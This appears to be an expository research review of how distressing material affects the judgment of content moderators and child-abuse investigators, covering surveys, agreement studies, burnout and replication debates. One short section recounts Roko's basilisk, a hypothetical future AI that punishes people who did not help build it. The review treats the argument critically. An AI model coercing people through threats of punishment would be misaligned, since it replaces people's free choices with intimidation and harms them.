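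The colour version seems to hold up well. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* reports two experiments that replicated it. In a further task, people who weren't sorting the colours into categories judged how similar they looked, and the mix of colours changed those judgments too. The change may therefore affect perception, and not only people's willingness to say "blue". The versions with faces and proposals are more relevant here, but their samples were small, and contributors to FORRT, a site on open and reproducible research, have called for replications with new data. The effect may also occur without a change in the mix, because recent items and answers may bias each new answer. A reviewer's judgments would then depend on the order of her queue even when the share of harmful posts stayed constant.

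### Whether less emotion can make judgment steadier

Desensitization is not necessarily bad for judgment. A surgeon who felt a patient's pain as strongly as the family did might operate worse, and a moderator who is no longer horrified by blood may more easily notice the news caption under an image. The colour photographs in Salerno's experiments made jurors less responsive to the defence evidence, apparently by disgusting them. Less disgusted jurors might have weighed that evidence better.

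Effron's experiments offer some support for this view. When he told participants to base their moral judgments on reason rather than emotion, they no longer judged familiar wrongdoing more leniently than new wrongdoing. A judgment that doesn't rest on a feeling need not change as the feeling fades. However, the result shows only that participants treated both alike, and they could have been too harsh or too lenient about both.

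The result also comes from people who set their emotions aside for a few minutes because an experimenter asked them to. A reviewer whose emotional reactions have faded over several years is in a different position. She may have relied mainly on those reactions to apply rules about how graphic a video is, and she may not notice that it now takes a worse video to produce the same reaction. A written scale with fixed examples would give her something else to judge by.

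The instruction to use reason may not help with contrast, either. Levari and colleagues paid students to judge blue dots consistently, but their standards still shifted, even though they had no strong feelings about the dots. A calm, experienced moderator could therefore still leave the street fight up on Monday and remove it on Tuesday.

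## Content moderators: distress and the accuracy of their decisions

Content moderators review disturbing material for months or years, whereas volunteers in experiments watch a few films or read two weeks of headlines. Several research groups have measured how distressed moderators are, but not whether the distressed ones make more mistakes.

### How common distress is

Gauthier and colleagues made the most careful measurements, in Microsoft-funded research on two groups. The larger group had 166 moderators who worked for contractors, mainly in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. They averaged three hours a day on potentially distressing content, and about two thirds had reviewed child abuse content. On questionnaires, 26% scored high enough for probable PTSD and 48.5% for probable depression.

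The smaller group included 19 moderators from the Seattle area and a comparison group of 26 people who labelled data or provided technical support. Interviewers asked each person about symptoms of PTSD and other disorders, and licensed psychologists reviewed their ratings every week. Five of the 19 moderators (26%) had passed the questionnaire's cut-off for probable PTSD, but the interviewers diagnosed current PTSD in only one. Fifteen percent of the comparison workers also passed the cut-off, and the interviewers diagnosed none of them. The larger group's figure, also 26%, might therefore have been lower if its members had been interviewed. But with only 19 moderators, one diagnosis is compatible with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to about 26%.

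The interviewers also rated the severity of PTSD symptoms from 0 to 80, but only in people with a qualifying trauma. All 19 moderators had one because of their job, but only one of the 26 comparison workers did. The other 25 apparently scored zero whatever their symptoms, so the difference between the moderators' average of 5.6 and the comparison workers' 0.04 may be overstated.

The results for depression are clearer but still rest on few people. A questionnaire identified probable depression in 42% of the moderators and 31% of the comparison workers, a difference that was not statistically significant. The interviewers found a current mood disorder in three moderators and no comparison workers, and past major depression in 58% of the moderators and 27% of the comparison workers. Nobody assessed the moderators before they started the job, so some of their past episodes may have happened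 before then.

Other surveys have used the CORE-10, which asks ten questions about distress in the past week and scores each answer from 0 to 4. In *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing*, Spence and colleagues (2024) recruited moderators through social media and professional networks and found moderate to severe distress in 35% of them. In *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, Spence and DeMarco (2025) surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at one international company and found it in 24%. People hurt by the job may be more likely to answer an open invitation, which could explain some of the gap. The moderators at the company were also younger and had spent an average of 21 months in the role, compared with 52 in the earlier survey.

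Moderators in Africa reported much more distress. Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Content Exposure*, surveyed 134 current and former moderators, most of whom had worked on TikTok or Meta's platforms. Their average CORE-10 score was 21.9, about twice the 10.7 that Spence and DeMarco found. Abdelkadir and colleagues recruited through online groups for moderators, though, and more than 60% of respondents had left the job.

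Whether a score of 10.7 is unusual depends on the baseline. Spence and DeMarco cite an average of 4.7 among 535 adults in the general population, less than half the score of the moderators at that company. Abdelkadir and colleagues give a typical score of 9.9, which would make those moderators' distress close to normal. The African average is high by either standard.

Comparing moderators with customer support workers may understate the harm from moderation, because customer support can also be stressful. At the company that Spence and DeMarco studied, 89 moderators had previously worked in customer support, and half of them said their wellbeing had improved since becoming moderators.

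### Whether more exposure means more distress

Researchers disagree about how much the amount of disturbing content matters. In Spence and DeMarco's survey, moderators who saw distressing content every day had an average CORE-10 distress score of 16.9. Those who saw it weekly or monthly averaged 12.7, hardly more than the 12.3 average among those who saw it less often.

Abdelkadir and colleagues also found more distress among people who were exposed more often. Their exposure scale had seven steps, from rarely to several times a day, and distress was about 0.9 points higher with each step up. People at the two ends would differ by about 5 points, close to the gap at Spence and DeMarco's company.

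By contrast, the number of hours a day moderators spent on distressing content did not significantly predict PTSD symptoms or depression in either of Gauthier and colleagues' groups. Negative automatic thoughts, such as "I am a failure", were the strongest predictor. Stress in the past month and avoidant coping, such as drinking or giving up on a problem, also tended to go with worse symptoms. Moderators who thought wellness was a low priority at their workplace were more depressed.

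Both results could be right, because the surveys measured different things. Someone who reviews distressing content for one hour a day and someone who reviews it for four would both count as "daily" in Spence and DeMarco's survey. Most of the moderators in Gauthier and colleagues' study reviewed such content for between one and four hours a day, probably because employers limited their hours. Gauthier and colleagues suspect they would have found a stronger relationship if some moderators had spent longer on it.

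The strength of the other predictors also doesn't show that they are more important causes. Depression partly consists of thoughts like "I am a failure", so a questionnaire about those thoughts will predict depression whatever caused it. Hours of exposure are not part of depression in this way. But Spence and DeMarco counted content that moderators themselves found distressing, and moderators who are already struggling may find more of what they review distressing, which could make exposure look more harmful than it is.

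In Spence and colleagues' 2024 survey, the link between exposure and distress was no longer significant once the analysis included support from colleagues, feedback about the importance of the work, and guilt about taking breaks. They infer that good working conditions protect moderators. But moderators with the most exposure might also have the least support and the most pressure to skip breaks, in which case these conditions could explain part of the original link. A more direct test of protection would be whether distress rises less with exposure among moderators who have supportive colleagues.

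People quitting can also distort survey results. Suppose 100 people start on a violent queue and 100 on a mild one, and 40 of the first group and 20 of the second become distressed. If 30 distressed people leave the violent queue and 5 leave the mild one, a survey of those still working would find distress in 10 of 70 moderators on the violent queue (14%) and 15 of 95 on the mild one (16%). The violent queue would look slightly safer even though twice as many people had become distressed there.

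There is some evidence that more distressed moderators are more likely to leave. One moderator interviewed for *The Psychological Impacts of Content Moderation on Content Moderators* (Spence, Bifulco and colleagues, 2023) said that turnover was always higher in the teams with the worst content. Among TikTok moderators in Africa, those who had left averaged 21.1 on the CORE-10, a measure of psychological distress, compared with 17.2 for those still working. But leaving may itself have added to their distress, since former moderators with another job scored about 4 points lower than those without one.

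Differences in who answers a survey can create the opposite error. Suppose 100 moderators see violence daily, 100 see it rarely, and 20 in each group are distressed. If all 20 distressed moderators with daily exposure respond because they blame the job, but only half of everyone else responds, the survey will find distress in 20 of 60 respondents with daily exposure (33%) and 10 of 50 with rare exposure (20%). This is a serious problem for surveys that spread through social networks. It is less likely to explain the result at the company Spence and DeMarco studied, where about 80% of the moderators responded, but their survey still missed everyone who had already quit.

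A better study would assess moderators before their first shift and follow them after they leave. Employers could not ethically make moderators view more violence as an experiment, but researchers could study what happens when a company changes its exposure limits or moves whole teams between queues.

### Judging images compared with only viewing them

Moderators have to think about what an image means, which might make them remember it better. Researchers at Flinders University tested this idea in three experiments, reported in *The role of decision making in the negative impact of content moderation* (2026). They randomly assigned participants to different tasks with negative images, measured their anxiety and mood before and after, and had them record any intrusive memories of the images.

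In the first experiment, 222 people judged either the content of the images or their composition. Those who judged the content had fewer intrusions and rated them as less unwanted and less emotionally intense, the opposite of what we would expect if thinking about meaning made the images more harmful. When the second experiment repeated the comparison with 225 people, there were no differences between the groups. In the third, 221 people either judged the content or just looked at the images. Negative mood rose more among those who just looked, but the groups did not differ in anxiety or intrusions.

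The benefit in the first experiment is doubtful because the other two did not reproduce it. But all three experiments are evidence against the idea that judging content makes viewing it worse, at least for these symptoms. If that is right, an employer would gain little by having software make the decision while a person still had to watch the video. The experiments didn't measure whether people judged the images correctly, and they compared types of task rather than the effects of quotas or penalties for mistakes.

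### Moderators' accounts of numbness

Spence and colleagues interviewed 11 moderators who had reviewed child sexual abuse material. Many described shutting down emotionally during their first few months, after which they could look at the material without an obvious reaction. One said colleagues seemed to "transform into robots". Another tried to think of the material as a television series that needed analysing, and said this had worked so far.

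The numbness was often selective. One moderator still found sexual abuse of animals very hard to review because they had a dog. If numbness changes decisions, a moderator's standards could drift for some kinds of content but not others.

Some moderators became more watchful. Spence and colleagues cite another study in which a moderator who had worked with hate speech caught herself checking white men's tattoos in the street for hate symbols. Several of the African moderators became afraid of strangers. But one former Meta moderator told Abdelkadir and colleagues that a road crash could start to seem "just funny" and unreal, and called this a way of coping.

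The first of these reactions might lead a moderator to flag a harmless tattoo, and the second might lead her to underrate the seriousness of a real death. But the interviewers did not compare anyone's decisions with correct answers.

### What is known about accuracy

Spence and colleagues cite press reporting that companies regularly audit moderators and expect more than 95% accuracy. A moderator who reviews 1,500 items a shift could meet that target and still make almost 75 mistakes. Companies also could not tell from the overall score whether those mistakes were random or concentrated in the posts the moderator reviewed after seeing a killing.

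None of these surveys and interview studies reports audit scores, error rates by content type, or changes in accuracy during a shift after exposure to disturbing material. Companies' internal audits and transparency reports may contain some of these figures. But researchers could not tell from error rates alone whether exposure caused the errors. They would also need a record of what the moderator had seen just before each decision.

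The evidence on accuracy is mostly opinion. *Perspectives on content severity among content moderation team members* examined the views of 34 moderators and 166 support staff on how content severity affects wellbeing and accuracy. According to TaskUs' *Impact of moderate severity content on moderator well being*, moderators often feel they must rush through less severe posts that need more interpretation, which can lower their accuracy scores. Some prefer graphic content because it is easier to classify.

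TaskUs supplies moderators to other companies, so it has an interest in blaming workflows rather than content, but its claim is plausible. A beheading may be horrible to watch but easy to classify, and an insult between friends may be very hard to judge even if it does the moderator no harm. Moderators might therefore make the fewest errors on the most disturbing posts, even if those posts caused errors on the ones that followed.

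Companies could test whether a disturbing post makes a moderator less accurate on the next one, using records they probably already have. If software fills the queue in a more or less arbitrary order, some ordinary posts will follow footage of a killing and others will follow spam. An analyst could compare the same moderator's accuracy on both kinds. Detecting a rise in the error rate from 5% to 6% would take about 8,100 audited posts of each kind. One person couldn't supply that many in a week, but a large company could collect them quickly. The auditors would have to judge each post without knowing what the moderator saw before it.

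Gauthier and colleagues suggest watching for slower reactions or lower efficiency as signs that a moderator needs a break. Records of these measures would also help researchers, if the researchers account for the difficulty of the posts. Moderators might reasonably worry that managers would use the same records to discipline them, and Gauthier and colleagues recommend not sharing individual results with the employer.

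### Quotas, changing rules and fatigue

Moderators would make mistakes even if nothing in the queue upset them. Tania Chatterjee and colleagues interviewed 16 moderators in India for *To let content be or not be* (2025). According to the University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025), these moderators routinely had to review about 1,500 items in an eight-hour shift. That allows 19 seconds per item with no breaks, or 17 seconds with an hour's break. A moderator who gave 19 seconds to a two-minute video would see less than a sixth of it.

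Chatterjee used screen sharing to watch some of the moderators work. They chose items they could assess quickly and left the complicated ones. On some platforms, removing a post took two steps, while making it less visible took four, so moderators were more likely to remove it. They also relied on tools that flagged particular words, because this was faster than reading in context. As a result, harmful posts stayed online and innocent ones were removed.

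Those errors could easily be mistaken for effects of distress. Moderators who avoid complicated posts to save time leave the same kind of gap as moderators who avoid upsetting ones. The two-step removal button could also make a moderator's threshold for harm look lower, even if their opinion of the post had not changed.

Unclear or changing rules cause another kind of error. A moderator in Colombia, quoted in UNI Global Union's *The People Behind the Screens*, complained that managers demanded more speed while punishing workers for missing a quality standard that changed every month. A decision could then count as a mistake only because the standard had changed. The Indian moderators had extensive guidelines but little training.

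The African moderators described pressures unrelated to the content. Some had moved to another country for the job, and their work permits had expired. One said that his heart failed him whenever he saw a police officer. Others worried about rent or about contracts that might end with two days' notice. Any of these worries could distract a moderator while she reads a post.

Managers there also tracked the share of time each person spent using the review system. A TikTok moderator told Abdelkadir and colleagues that after finishing an hour's videos, he had to keep refreshing an empty queue to stop his recorded usage from falling. He could have used that time to recover or to look at a difficult video again. Measures that protect moderators can also conflict with such targets. In *HateBuffer* (2025), softening the wording of hate speech made the review task take longer but did not change measured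 fatigue.

An audit could help separate these causes, because each should produce errors in different places. The predictions below are untested.

| Possible cause | Where extra errors should appear |
|---|---|
| Lingering distress | On all kinds of posts soon after a graphic one |
| Avoidance | On graphic posts that the moderator closed quickly |
| Quotas | On long or complicated posts, especially when she is behind target |
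| Changed rules | On posts affected by the new rule, across the whole team |
| Fatigue | Late in the shift, after mild posts as well as graphic ones |

Distressing material may also cause mistakes indirectly, by disrupting moderators' sleep. Moderators told Spence and colleagues about nightmares and nights of two or three hours' sleep, and one struggled to stay awake at work. If so, an analysis that treats fatigue as a separate cause will underestimate the effect of the material.

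## Investigators of child abuse material: secondary traumatic stress and job performance

Police investigators who handle child abuse cases see some of the same material as content moderators, often for years. Their decisions can help send someone to prison or lead officers to a child who is still being abused. In the United States, 61 specialized task forces include more than 7,000 investigators and forensic examiners who may see this material, according to *Correlates of intimate relationship satisfaction among investigators of child sexual abuse material*. Investigators identify suspects and build cases, while examiners extract and analyse evidence from seized devices. *How we can protect the protectors* notes that officers may also read online conversations or work directly with victims and offenders.

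In Britain, software first compares the files on a seized device with a national database of known images. An analyst then looks at the files it did not recognise and decides whether each image shows a child, whether it is illegal, and which of three legal categories of severity it belongs to. The results go into a report for the court, and more serious images lead to longer sentences. If an analyst wrongly judges an image to be legal, it drops out of the investigation, and police lose any chance of using it to find the child.

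### How common symptoms are

Cullen and Duran (2026), in *Exposure to traumatic material in criminal justice analysts and investigators*, reviewed 62 studies of staff who encounter other people's trauma indirectly. These staff included emergency call takers, crime scene investigators and people who view abuse images. Twenty-five studies reported secondary traumatic stress, and only four found no link between indirect exposure and distress.

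But not all of the other 58 demonstrated a link. Eighteen of the 62 studies were purely qualitative, so they could describe distress but not measure whether it rose with exposure. Cullen and Duran also searched for terms such as "secondary trauma" and "psychological distress", which may have favoured research that found a problem.

One survey in the review covered 28 of the 33 eligible investigators at a federal agency's computer forensics laboratory. They searched seized devices for seven or eight hours a day, and those assigned to child abuse cases saw at least 25,000 disturbing images a year. They averaged 36 on the Secondary Traumatic Stress Scale, which runs from 17 to 85. Scores above 38 count as moderate and scores above 49 as high. Five investigators had high scores, five had moderate scores, and the other 18 scored lower. Burnout was more common, with 15 reporting high exhaustion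 and 12 high cynicism.

Larger surveys also suggest that serious symptoms affect a minority. *Crimes Against Caring* (2017) used data from 433 members of the American task forces, and Cullen and Duran report that about a quarter had high secondary traumatic stress. Across the studies they reviewed, 3.5% to 17% of staff had clinically significant PTSD.

Some higher figures are based on a looser standard. Cullen and Duran cite research in which more than half of child abuse investigators experienced secondary traumatic stress, but only 11% had it at high or severe levels. *Protecting the Protectors*, a study of British investigators, describes what is probably the same research as finding that over half of detectives had at least one trauma symptom. A single symptom, such as an unwanted memory, is not enough for a diagnosis.

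### What predicts symptoms

At the forensics laboratory, investigators who had worked with disturbing material for longer had more symptoms (r = 0.39). With only 28 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 0.67. The number of cases they had worked on did not predict symptoms. In a master's thesis, *The Dirty Work Of Law Enforcement*, Harms (2011) surveyed 45 investigators and found that neither the number of cases nor the length of time predicted symptoms.

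The number of cases may be a poor measure of exposure. At the laboratory, one computer might hold no illegal images and another 10,000, so two investigators with 50 cases each could have seen very different numbers of images. Length of service is also an imperfect measure because the most distressed investigators, like the most distressed moderators, may already have left.

Studies that asked how often people saw disturbing material were more likely to find a link between exposure and secondary traumatic stress. *Secondary Traumatic Stress Among Internet Crimes Against Children Task Force Personnel* (Bourke and Craun, 2013) reports a survey of about 600 members of the American task forces. According to Cullen and Duran, the risk factors it identified included frequent exposure, difficulty coping with the material, denial and increased substance use. Social support and feeling valued were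 associated with fewer symptoms.

The evidence on relying on colleagues is mixed. Cullen and Duran list it as protective in a later survey by Bourke and Craun of 965 American and British investigators. At the forensics laboratory, though, people who relied more on coworkers had more symptoms (r = 0.42). Support may reduce distress while distress also leads people to seek support, and a survey taken at one time can't separate these effects. Only two of the 62 studies followed people over time. One, a three-year study of sex offender investigation coordinators, was among the four that found no link between exposure and distress.

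Interviews provide more detail about the symptoms. Burns and colleagues interviewed 14 members of Royal Canadian Mounted Police teams for *The emotional impact on and coping strategies employed by police teams* (2008). The officers described having intrusive thoughts outside work, feeling isolated from people who could not understand the job, and becoming more protective of children. They did not complete a scale of secondary traumatic stress, so the interviews provide little evidence of how common these reactions are.

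### Investigators who cope well

Many investigators get satisfaction from the work. The analysts interviewed for *Impact of Traumatic Material on Professionals in Analytical and Secondary Investigative Roles* reported negative reactions but also took pleasure in helping people. At the forensics laboratory, the average score for professional efficacy, the feeling of doing the job effectively, was towards the top of the normal range. Only 5 of the 28 scored low, although more than half were exhausted.

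Researchers may have understated these benefits because they seldom asked about them. *Wellbeing Among Police Personnel Investigating Online Child Sexual Abuse*, a scoping review, notes that surveys measured satisfaction less often than traumatic stress.

Successful cases seem to help too. *Protecting the Protectors* reports that job success and support from the organization were associated with better mental health. However, Cullen and Duran note that staff often never hear how their cases ended. A moderator who deletes a video usually has even less reason to think she has helped a particular person. Rates of distress among investigators may therefore not apply to moderators, even when the images are similar.

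None of this shows that satisfied investigators make better decisions. On the efficacy questionnaire, people report whether they agree with statements such as "I can effectively solve the problems that arise in my work", and someone who consistently misjudges images could sincerely agree.

### How often examiners agree

Two British studies measured classification decisions directly. In *The Challenges of Identifying and Classifying Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Kloess, Woodhams and colleagues, 2017), an experienced image analyst and four police employees sorted files from one offender's collection. The police employees handled sensitive data every day but did not classify abuse images in their current jobs. Each pair of coders had between 1,212 and 2,233 images in common.

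The pairs agreed on 87% to 95% of images, which sounds better than it is. Most of the images were legal, so coders could often agree by chance. If two people each picked 10% of the files at random and called them illegal, they would agree on 82% of the collection without looking at anything. Researchers correct for this with kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

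A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappas for the ten pairs ranged from 0.39 to 0.73. Three reached 0.61, the cut-off the researchers used for acceptable agreement, and a fourth was just below it.

The two coders with the lowest kappa agreed on 87% of 1,815 images. But the published percentages imply that about 340 images were judged illegal by at least one of them, and only about 105 by both. Whether the other 235 or so were classed as illegal depended on which coder judged them.

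*The challenges of identifying and classifying child sexual exploitation material* (Kloess, Woodhams and Hamilton-Giachritsis, 2021) reports how consistently five analysts independently classified 99 files from closed cases. The analysts did this work daily and had 3.5 to 12 years of experience. Their agreement on the legal category was close to perfect (kappa = 0.91), and it was highest for the most severe category (0.94).

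The second task was different, so the better result doesn't show that daily practice improves judgment. The earlier coders had to find illegal images in a large, mostly legal collection. The later analysts sorted images by severity, and the head of their unit had chosen those images from cases that ended in convictions. Few if any of the images were legal, so the study could not measure false alarms.

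The experienced analysts agreed much less about age. For the same images, one analyst's estimates averaged 4.1 years and another's 7.7. Nobody estimated an age above 16, so these differences would not have changed whether an image was legal. The differences suggest that experienced analysts can apply consistently different standards, which could matter when the person shown is close to 18.

### Agreement and correct answers

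Agreement between colleagues doesn't show that they are right, because they can make the same mistakes. Kloess and colleagues describe a test by Cattaneo and colleagues (2009) that had known correct answers. Doctors and lay people looked at legal pictures of physically mature women and judged whether the women were under 18. Both groups did badly, and the doctors did no better. Some errors therefore come from missing information, and even a rested, healthy examiner would make them.

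Legal rules can also shift an examiner's threshold. One analyst in the 2021 study said he had to be satisfied that a jury would also be confident the image showed a child. An examiner who applied that test might reject an image he thought was illegal, and researchers could mistake his caution for avoidance or numbness.

A coder in the 2017 study felt that she was calling more images illegal than she had in an earlier session, and did not know why. With borderline images, she worried about "doing them a disservice" if she left out a possible victim. The change could have come from distress, or equally from a reasonable view that missing a victim is worse than flagging an innocent photograph.

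Neither study measured the participants' symptoms, so neither can link distress to disagreement or error. Five people would also have been too few, because reliably detecting a moderate correlation of 0.3 between symptoms and error rates takes about 85. The unit in the 2021 study employed only 10 to 12 people, so a large enough study would need several police forces to take part.

### Possible routes from symptoms to errors

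Researchers have measured several symptoms that could plausibly affect classification. The effects on answers in the last column are inferences.

| Route | What researchers measured | Possible effect on answers |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Questionnaires and interviews about avoiding cases, thoughts and feelings | Skipped or skimmed images, and missed evidence |
| Heightened suspicion | Self-reported distrust, which was higher among people with more symptoms | More innocent photographs judged illegal |
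| Poor sleep | Self-reported nightmares and disturbed sleep | Slower decisions and more careless errors |
| Detachment | Self-reported cynicism and emotional distance | Less care, or calmer judgment |

Avoidance relates most directly to the work. Cullen and Duran found that it was the most frequently reported negative way of coping, and the Secondary Traumatic Stress Scale includes an item about wanting to avoid working on some cases. But an examiner who wants to avoid a case might still review all its images carefully because a child could be at risk.

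Timing logs would not easily reveal avoidance, because a two-second look at a severe image could mean that the examiner couldn't bear it or that two seconds was enough. Coders in the 2017 study found images of obvious abuse very easy to classify, and one said "you can just whizz through those". A better test would check whether examiners noticed details that take longer to see, such as an object in the background that might identify the location.

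There is strong evidence that investigators can feel more suspicious of other people, but only weak evidence that this affects their decisions. At the forensics laboratory, distrust of the general public was very closely correlated with secondary traumatic stress (r = 0.81). Some of this correlation may come from overlap between the questions, since the stress scale asks whether people expected something bad to happen. *Practices and Policies Around Wellness* reports that investigators can become more alert to possible abusers among the people they know. This doesn't establish whether they also become more likely to judge a family's beach photograph illegal. The coders in the 2017 study found such photographs difficult for ordinary reasons, such as not knowing who had taken them.

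Cullen and Duran cite a study based on 40 interviews in which half of the participants had disturbed sleep. Sleep loss impairs attention in general, so it could plausibly lead to errors at work, but questionnaires about nightmares do not measure how well people work the next day. Large caseloads could also cause both the poor sleep and the errors.

Detachment could help or harm judgment in investigators, as in desensitized moderators. Several studies in the review describe emotional distance as a way to get through the work, but long-term reliance on it is also among the risk factors.

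Absences and resignations don't measure accuracy, although employers often have better records of them than of errors. At the forensics laboratory, investigators with more symptoms were more likely to think about leaving (r = 0.51), but someone who plans to leave may still classify images accurately. If experienced examiners leave and newcomers replace them, the unit's accuracy may suffer even if distress never affected any individual's judgment.

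### What burnout research in medicine suggests

Medicine has much more evidence on whether struggling workers make more mistakes. Panagioti and colleagues (2018), in *Association Between Physician Burnout and Patient Safety, Professionalism, and Patient Satisfaction*, pooled 47 studies of more than 42,000 doctors. Burnout was associated with roughly twice the odds of a patient safety incident. The association was stronger when doctors reported the incidents themselves than when researchers used recorded ones. A 2024 meta-analysis of 85 studies by Li and colleagues also linked burnout among nurses to more medication errors, infections and falls. Nearly all the studies, however, collected data at only one point in time.

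The difference may partly arise because burned-out people remember or admit more of their mistakes. If two groups of doctors each made 100 errors, and the burned-out group reported 60 while the other reported 30, a survey would show twice as many errors in the burned-out group even though both groups performed equally well. Serious mistakes can also cause burnout, so the two could be linked even if burnout didn't impair anyone's work.

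Recorded errors have the opposite weakness, because hospitals miss many of them. If burned-out staff also file fewer incident reports, a real effect of burnout on errors could be missing from the records. Even if errors go unrecorded at random, the records may contain too few to show a difference.

Fahrenkopf and colleagues (2008) avoided some of these problems in *Rates of medication errors among depressed and burnt out residents* by searching for medication errors made by 123 trainee doctors at three American children's hospitals instead of relying on the doctors' own accounts. The 92 who were burned out made errors at about the same rate as the others. The 24 who were depressed made errors at about six times the rate of those who were not. The search found only 45 errors by participants, so the size of that difference is very uncertain, and the depressed doctors may have differed from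 their colleagues in other ways.

An investigator who says she can't concentrate may be right, or she may be judging her work harshly because she is exhausted. The results from the children's hospitals suggest that depression and burnout may affect accuracy differently, so a single distress score could hide an effect. Police forces that already have a second analyst check some classifications could compare the results of those checks with confidential measures of depression and burnout, without showing anyone additional images.

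## Ideas that disturb: information hazards, death, free will and repeated falsehoods

A text can unsettle a moderator without describing violence. For example, a forum post might convince her that an atrocity never happened, or that nobody is responsible for what they do. Her errors could then outlast any distress, because a changed belief can affect how she judges every later post on the subject.

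### Information that harms the person who knows it

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when people spread, or might spread, true information that could cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Many of the dangers Bostrom has in mind are to other people. *Types of information hazards*, a list of his definitions, mentions the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen and a blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon.

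Some of Bostrom's types of hazard involve harm to the person who receives the information. A psychological reaction hazard is the risk that information will sadden or disappoint someone, or cause them other psychological harm. This includes mindset hazards, which change a person's basic attitudes for the worse. Distraction and temptation hazards arise when information draws someone away from what they meant to do. Biasing hazards arise when information strengthens a bias they already have.

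A reference page on the Alignment Forum, also called *Information Hazards*, lists psychological reaction hazards under risks to valuable states and activities, and distraction and biasing hazards under irrationality and error. This is close to the distinction between harm to a reviewer and harm to her answers. A moderator who reads accurate figures on child abuse might be miserable for a week but still judge posts as well as ever, while one who reads a cheerful but slanted article might become biased without feeling upset.

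Bostrom's definition of an information hazard covers only true information. An invented report of a massacre can upset a moderator as much as a real one, but it falls outside the definition. Manipulative text can be true or false. For example, an extremist recruiter could post only accurate reports of crimes by one ethnic group, and a reader who believed them might greatly overestimate how common such crimes are.

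Whether a change of belief counts as an error therefore depends on the text. A moderator who comes to believe an upsetting fact has become better informed, while one who comes to believe a false headline has made a mistake that researchers can score. Researchers can't score a change in belief about free will this way, because philosophers still disagree about whether people have it.

### Roko's basilisk

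Roko's basilisk is probably the best-known argument that some people have thought dangerous to read. In 2010, a LessWrong forum user called Roko suggested that a future AI built to do as much good as possible might punish people who had known it could exist but had not done enough to help create it. The AI could not change the past, but people who predicted the punishment might work harder to help create the AI, which would give it a reason to be the kind of system that carries out the punishment. Only people who had thought about the threat could respond to it, so on this argument, learning about it put them at risk.

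One objection is that punishing people would achieve nothing once the AI existed. Defenders of the argument have to rely on unusual theories of decision-making, in which an agent sticks to a policy because others could have predicted it. Even under those theories, threatening someone who ignores such threats would be pointless.

Roko wrote that one person had terrible nightmares about the idea. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's founder, deleted the post and banned discussion of it for several years, though he later said he had not thought the argument was correct. Reports of other distressed readers followed.

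These reports are very weak evidence about how dangerous the argument is. Nobody counted the readers who were not upset by it, or checked whether those who lost sleep were already anxious. The ban may also have frightened people by making the argument look more dangerous than it was. If the argument is unsound, it is not an information hazard in Bostrom's sense, although it could still have caused the nightmares.

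### Reminders of death

Watching a killing also reminds a moderator that she will die. According to terror management theory, such reminders make people defend their culture's values more strongly. Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, describe the usual method, in which some participants write about their own death and others write about something else, such as dental pain. Researchers then compare the two groups' social judgments or political views. If the theory is right, a moderator who has just seen a death might be harsher in judging posts that criticise her country or religion.

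The early evidence looked strong, but many of the experiments were very small. A 2010 meta-analysis by Burke and colleagues put the average effect at roughly 0.8 standard deviations, which is large for social psychology. The first experiment had 32 participants, and some later ones had as few as 17.

The Center for Open Science's *Many Labs 4* set out to test whether replications fail because the people running them lack expertise. Laboratories repeated a 1994 experiment in which Americans who had written about death showed a stronger preference for an essay praising the United States over one criticising it. Some followed a procedure developed with the original researchers, while others designed their own. Across 21 laboratories and 2,220 participants, the difference was 0.07 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.17. Since the effect did not appear under either procedure,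 the project could not show whether expert advice helps.

*Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* reports two experiments, with 101 people in Norway and 784 in the United States, that also failed to reproduce an effect on patriotism.

Researchers still disagree about how much of the theory the evidence supports. In *Managing the terror of publication bias* (2025), Chen and colleagues applied several statistical methods to between 643 and 825 studies and got conflicting answers. They concluded that some studies detected real effects but many individual findings may be spurious. They advised researchers planning replications to assume a correlation of 0.18, or about 0.37 standard deviations, which is less than half the 2010 estimate.

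Even if that figure is right, most of the experiments were too small to detect the effect reliably. The typical study had around 28 people in each group, so an effect of 0.37 would reach statistical significance only about 28% of the time.

In Replication Index's *R.I.P Terror Management* (2025), a critic reanalysed the data and reached a harsher conclusion. He used z-curve, which estimates from the strength of published results how often all the experiments, including unpublished ones, would have succeeded, and got 11%, with an interval from 5% to 21%. About 5% of experiments would succeed by chance even if death reminders had no effect, so the data can't rule out that all the positive results were false.

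But the interval also allows for some real effects, and 15 of the studies had results too strong to be due to chance. The critic notes that fraud or calculation errors could produce such results. His claim that the literature contains no credible findings seems too strong, but he is right that nobody can reliably tell which findings are true. So an employer has little reason to expect a reminder of death to bias a moderator in a particular direction.

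Reminders of death may affect judgment differently depending on what people have in mind, if they affect it at all. *Do Salient Social Norms Moderate Mortality Salience Effects?* pooled 64 results from experiments that paired reminders of death with reminders of a social norm. The combined effect was 0.34 standard deviations, but estimates that allowed for publication bias were smaller. If the effect is real, a moderator thinking about fairness might judge more fairly after a reminder of death, and one thinking about loyalty might judge less fairly.

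### Texts that deny free will

Research on free will has tested more directly whether a short text changes beliefs and whether the change affects behaviour. In 2008, Vohs and Schooler had some participants read a passage by the biologist Francis Crick arguing that free will is an illusion, while others read a passage from the same book that did not mention free will. In another experiment, participants read and thought about statements for or against free will. In both experiments, people who read the arguments against free will believed in it less and were more willing to cheat on a test.

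Later experiments linked such texts to aggression, prejudice and less helpful behaviour, but several large attempts to replicate the main findings failed. *Manipulating belief in free will and its downstream consequences* (Genschow, Cracco and colleagues, 2022) then pooled 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished. Its team included Schooler, who had helped run the original study.

The texts lowered people's stated belief in free will by an average of 0.29 standard deviations. The fall was larger in published experiments (0.51) than in unpublished ones (0.23), but it was significant even in the unpublished ones alone. A text on its own had a small effect (0.18), while a text combined with a series of statements had a much larger one (0.79). Some of this gap may come from the comparison groups, since experiments with the combined version always compared readers with people who had read arguments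 in favour of free will.

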